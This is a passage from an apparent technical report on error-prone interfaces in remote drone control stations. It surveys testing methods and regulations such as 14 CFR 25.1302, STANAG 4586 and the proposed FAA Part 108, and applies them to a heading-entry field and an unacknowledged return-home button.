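| HIFuzz, automated | Bad combinations of action, mode and timing | What a person would notice | 700 simulated flights | Once the software runs |
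| HIFuzz, with people | Confusing behaviour and unrealistic tasks | Faults that appear only outdoors | 29 simulated flights, two testers | Once the controls work |
| HIFuzz, in the field | Effects of stress, glare and real radio links | Rare errors | One flight, after a safety review | Once the aircraft flies |

STPA is the best place to start for a new control station, because it needs only a diagram and a few informed people, and it produces results while a designer can still easily change a label. It also shows which rules are worth checking formally. Chambers and colleagues point out that formal methods are only as good as their assumptions, and a model whose author didn't know that the field drops digits will pass every check.

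A team with an existing station may get more from automated tests. HIFuzz varied throttle positions and modes, but a team could use the same approach to type numbers of two to five digits into every number field, much as Cauchi and colleagues did with simulated keystrokes for medical devices. Testing the handover at Nogales would have taken even less work, because two consoles with three lever positions each have only nine combinations.

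## What standards and regulators require of the interface

The most detailed binding rule on crew error covers airliner cockpits. The documents written for control stations are mostly advice, military agreements or proposals. Where no binding rule applies, an engineer who finds a faulty data-entry field before flight will have a harder time persuading somebody to pay for the change.

### The airliner rule

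Companies seeking US certification for a new airliner must comply with Section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA (2013) added it after a working group noted that design can contribute to crew error and recommended more explicit requirements. The current text, published online in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, has four parts.

- Under (a), the crew must have the controls and information they need for their tasks.
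- Under (b), these must be clear, unambiguous and usable in the time available. Paragraph (b)(3) adds that they must make the crew aware of the effects of their actions, "if awareness is required for safe operation".
- Under (c), the equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and let the crew intervene.
- Under (d), the equipment must help the crew manage errors that a designer can reasonably expect in service, "to the extent practicable".

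Paragraph (d) excludes recklessness, malice, acts under duress and errors of manual flying skill, but it does not exclude a dropped digit. An older rule, Section 25.777(a), addresses accidental activation more directly. It requires manufacturers to place each cockpit control to prevent confusion and inadvertent operation.

The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) is an advisory circular, so it describes one acceptable way to comply, and a manufacturer may propose another. The design guidance in Chapter 5 calls for feedback that shows the commanded value, that a slow function is still in progress, and the actual state if it differs from the commanded one. The crew should also get a clear sign if the system doesn't accept an input. The circular doesn't distinguish between a command being sent and being received, probably because a command from a cockpit switch is seldom lost on the way to the computer.

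The circular lists several remedies for errors. The design can help the crew detect and reverse a mistake, make its effects evident and survivable, discourage it with guards, interlocks or confirmation steps, or block its effects through system logic. An engineer following the order of preference in MIL-STD-882E would start with the last option, system logic.

EASA, the European regulator, has a nearly identical airliner provision, CS 25.1302, with its own guidance. In the United States and Europe, manufacturers can also use an industry method for predicting crew errors, published by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2024). For certification, it covers what a qualified crew might wrongly do or fail to do on the flight deck.

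Guidance still lags behind newer kinds of control. In August 2026 the FAA issued draft guidance that covers touchscreens and voice commands (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands*).

The A320, A330, A340 and 777 all entered service before 2013, so their original designs did not have to meet the rule. The rule also applies only to equipment that crews use from their normal seats on the flight deck, so it does not cover a supervisor's desk in Guam.

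### NASA's guidelines for remote pilot stations

Alan Hobbs and Beth Lyall wrote their guidelines for NASA in the mid-2010s to cover large remotely piloted aircraft that share airspace with airliners. NASA doesn't regulate civil aviation, so the guidelines are advice.

Hobbs and Lyall grouped the remote pilot's responsibilities into managing, aviating, navigating and communicating, then asked what the pilot would need for each. The resulting guidelines cover the tasks the pilot must be able to perform, the information on the displays, the control inputs and the properties of the interface.

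The guidelines are strongest on matters that airliner rules don't need to cover, such as the state of the command link, what the aircraft will do if the link fails, and the transfer of control between stations. The Nogales crew lacked a good display of all three. On wrong entries and accidental activation, the guidelines rely more on general human-factors principles, many from older standards. A company can ignore the guidelines unless a customer or regulator writes them into a contract or certification plan.

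### NATO's two agreements

A STANAG is a NATO standardisation agreement. It commits the countries that ratify it, and it applies to a manufacturer when a defence ministry puts it in a contract.

STANAG 4586 lets one country's control station command another country's drone. Most of the standard defines messages, several of which relate to interface errors. The numbers below are from Edition 2, issued in 2007.

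| Message | What it does | Error it could expose or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1300 | Gives the station the permitted range for a field | An impossible heading such as 900 |
| 1400 | Acknowledges that a message has arrived | A lost command |
| 104 | Reports the heading, altitude and speed the aircraft is trying to reach | A value that changed on the way |
| 46 | Arms the system that ends a flight, then triggers it as a separate command | An accidental press |

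Message 1400 means "received", not "accepted" or "completed". Message 1401 sets which messages need an acknowledgement, so an operator may not get one for a particular command. The agreement also covers the human-computer interface but, like MAVLink, leaves the screen layout to the designer.

STANAG 4671 is an airworthiness standard that adapts European light-aircraft rules to fixed-wing military drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. It adds Subpart H on the command link and Subpart I on the control station. It requires that the crew have information on the state of the link and that there be a plan for losing it. It also carries over from the light-aircraft rules the principle that controls must be placed to prevent confusion and accidental operation. Clause 1412 requires a means of emergency recovery. The standard's wording on number entry is broad, so a manufacturer and a certifying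 authority would have to agree on what it means for a particular field.

### Part 108 and simplified controls

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. It would cover aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including payload (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). They would fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground, from access-controlled sites (FAA, *BVLOS Fact Sheet*).

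Proposed section 108.810 would require "simplified user interaction". According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments, the people overseeing flights would issue high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly.

Two roles would replace the remote pilot. Under section 108.305, as Autonomy Global (2025) summarises it, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation and for staff training. A flight coordinator, whose role Pilot Institute traces to section 108.310, would oversee the flights. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. The FAA's reason, quoted by DroneXL (2025), is the automation, since someone who never flies the aircraft by hand has little use for a pilot's training in manual flying.

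This would remove some errors completely, because a coordinator with no control stick or throttle can't push the stick the wrong way as the drone flies home, or leave the throttle badly set before a takeover. Wrong values, lost commands and selection of the wrong aircraft would remain, and would make up a larger share of the possible errors. The coordinator would also have fewer ways to recover from them.

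The detailed interface requirements would come mainly from industry standards. Under proposed section 108.715, a manufacturer would declare that its design meets standards the FAA has accepted. Protection against a dropped digit would therefore depend on what an industry committee wrote and whether the manufacturer tested its design honestly.

None of this is law yet, and the final text may differ from the proposal on any of these points. The FAA received more than a million comments and reopened the comment period in January 2026. In the reopening notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the agency sought views on right of way and on equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible, not on controls. It sent a final version to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July 2026, but the contents were not public at the time (Harrison, 2026,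 *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline and that the rule was still under review the next morning.

Even a final Part 108 would not cover the converted Caravans, which weigh about four tonnes. Section 23.2600(b) of Part 23, the US rules for small aeroplanes, requires in general terms that the design minimise crew errors that could create additional hazards. It was written for aircraft with a pilot on board, so applying it to a control station takes some interpretation.

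### European rules on certified drones

The European Union sorts drone operations into open, specific and certified categories. Article 6 of Regulation 2019/947 puts the riskiest operations, such as carrying people, in the certified category. Article 40 of Regulation 2019/945 requires certification for some drones themselves, including large drones designed to fly over crowds and any drone whose risks the authority thinks only certification can control.

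In 2024 the EU adapted its legally binding aircraft certification rules to drones through Delegated Regulation 2024/1108, so manufacturers now have a legal route to a certificate. The 2024 changes did not include licences for remote pilots or rules for certified operations.

The law is much less specific about screens and buttons. Annex II of the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, requires designers to "minimise errors which could contribute to the creation of hazards", and the certification rules can apply this requirement to drones. EASA then sets the technical conditions for each product. For drones of up to 600 kilograms that carry no people, it has published a special condition that mostly states objectives. A special condition binds a manufacturer once EASA includes it in the basis for the product's certificate.

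For operators in the middle category, EASA accepts a risk assessment method known as SORA, which includes safety objectives on protecting the aircraft from human error and on evaluating the interface. Operators must provide stronger evidence for riskier operations.

| Document | Status | Wrong entries | Confirmation | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1302 and 25.777 | Binding for new airliners | 25.1302(d) | 25.1302(b)(3) | 25.777(a) |
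| AC 25.1302-1 | Advice | Detect, reverse or block | Show progress, result and refusal | Guards, interlocks, confirmation steps |
| Hobbs and Lyall | Advice | General principles | Feedback and link status | General principles |
| STANAG 4586 | Binding through ratification or contract | Permitted ranges | Receipt, if configured, and reported targets | Separate arming for flight termination |
| STANAG 4671 | Binding through ratification or contract | Broad wording | Link status | Placement of controls |
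| Part 108 | Proposal | Left mainly to industry standards | Left mainly to industry standards | Left mainly to industry standards |
| EU rules on certified drones | Binding, with details set for each product | Duty to minimise errors | Duty to inform the crew clearly | Duty to minimise errors |

### A heading field that silently accepts two digits

None of these documents appears to specify the number of digits in a heading, so a field that accepts 90 for 090 without alerting the operator could only break a more general requirement.

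If the heading field changes an entry of 90 to 090, it probably satisfies the airliner rule, because the aircraft does what the operator wanted and the screen shows it. If the field displays "90" while waiting for a third digit, it should fail 25.1302(b)(3), since the aircraft is still on its old heading. If the software turns 90 into 900 and caps that at 360, its behaviour is hardly "predictable and unambiguous", as (c)(1) requires.

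I expect a certifying engineer would reject the second and third designs, though another engineer could be more lenient. The rule assumes qualified pilots who have trained on the equipment, but paragraph (d) still covers the errors that designers can expect from them. A manufacturer could argue that these pilots learn to give headings in three digits, but the AirAsia X captain who left out a zero at Sydney was fully qualified. The words "to the extent practicable" don't help the manufacturer much, because refusing a short entry takes very little code.

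STANAG 4586 would prevent fewer entry errors. The station converts the typed digits into a heading before sending it, so it could pad them in any way and still produce a valid message. A range check would stop 900 but not 360. Message 104 would give the station the heading the aircraft actually holds, which could reveal the error if the designer displayed it where the operator would see it.

The European duty to minimise errors raises the same argument as the airliner rule, but there is less text to settle it. Under Part 108 the field might not exist, since a flight coordinator would normally choose a destination or an action. If an accepted standard did require three digits, the manufacturer's declaration of compliance would be false, which is much easier to establish than ambiguity.

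### A "return home" button with no acknowledgement

This case breaches 25.1302(b)(3) more clearly. An operator who orders an aircraft home needs to know whether it is returning, so awareness is "required for safe operation".

The manufacturer's best reply is that the map provides feedback by showing the aircraft turn. This works when the aircraft is flying away from home, because a turn at the usual 3 degrees per second soon becomes visible. If the aircraft is already heading roughly towards home on its planned route, the map looks the same whether or not the command arrived. The operator learns that it didn't arrive only when the aircraft turns off towards its next waypoint. The rule sets no time limit for feedback, so the two sides could dispute whether such late feedback is enough. The circular's advice to show progress and refusals would settle the question if it were binding.

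A station could conform to STANAG 4586 and still have this button. The protocol provides an acknowledgement, but somebody has to configure and display it. STANAG 4671's plan for a lost link helps if the link fails completely, because the aircraft will then follow its stored procedure, which may well bring it home. The plan doesn't help when a working link loses one message, because neither the aircraft nor the station detects a fault.

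However, a button that turns an aircraft round in one press is easy to press by accident. 25.777(a) would at least require a sensible position for it. A cover or a second press would give more protection but delay the command. The circular mentions both and does not recommend one over the other, which seems right to me for this button. An unwanted return home is usually easy to cancel, provided the operator can tell that it has started.

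Part 108 matters more for this design than for the heading field, because a flight coordinator would have high-level commands such as "return home" and no control stick to fall back on. Whether a missing acknowledgement breached the rule would again depend on the industry standard.

### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A prescriptive rule specifies the design, for example by requiring a heading field to refuse any entry that does not have three digits. Under a performance-based rule, the manufacturer chooses how to achieve a required result, such as the operator being able to detect a wrong heading.

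The main argument for performance-based rules is that technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, published by the uncrewed-vehicle industry's trade association, AUVSI, favours consensus standards over prescriptive language in the rule itself. Part 108 supports this argument, since it still had no final rule 16 months after it was proposed, and a committee can usually revise a standard in less time.

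Rules that don't fit a new design are also expensive, because the FAA has to write special conditions for each product. In August 2026 it proposed them for a Robinson R66 helicopter whose new electronic controls remove the mechanical feedback pilots used to feel. *FAA Proposes Special Conditions For Skyryse Fly-By-Wire R66* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency wanted pilots to stay aware of the control limits. In a separate proposal to update the airliner rules, the Department of Transportation expects fewer exemptions and special conditions to cut the cost and time of certification while maintaining or increasing safety.

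The first argument for more explicit rules is the one that led to 25.1302. Regulators already had broad requirements for equipment, training and licences, but crews were still making errors that the design had encouraged. Vague wording also makes compliance hard to check. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticizes the Part 108 proposal for repeatedly using "scalable" without defining it. The word "unambiguous" causes the same problem in interface rules, as the example of the waiting heading field shows.

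Vague requirements are a more serious problem when manufacturers declare their own compliance. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* points out that the burden of the declaration falls on the manufacturer. That gives a careful company a reason to test thoroughly, but it may also encourage a careless one to interpret "unambiguous" loosely, and nobody outside the company may inspect the field until after an accident.

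Part 108 isn't purely performance-based, and some of the strongest objections are to its requirements for how drones are controlled. DJI, the drone manufacturer, objects that section 108.810 would accept only highly automated drones, when people fly most of today's drones by hand. Aloft, a drone software company, told the FAA that most flights beyond visual range safely combine automation and human control. DroneXL (2025) published a proposal for a separate track, with a certificated pilot always in the loop and no simplified interface. These commenters have a commercial or professional interest in manual flying. Thousands of past waivers show that regulators have allowed such flights, but they don't show how often the pilots made errors. Still, if the FAA wants people to be able to recover from a bad command, it could require that result and let companies show that a stick, a button or the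 software achieves it.

I think the prescriptive side has the better case for the two designs here, refusing a malformed number and showing the aircraft's reply. Both are inexpensive to build, easy to test and unlikely to go out of date, so a short list of such requirements would burden innovators very little. The case is weaker for handovers between a person and an autonomous agent, because nobody yet has good evidence for one particular display.
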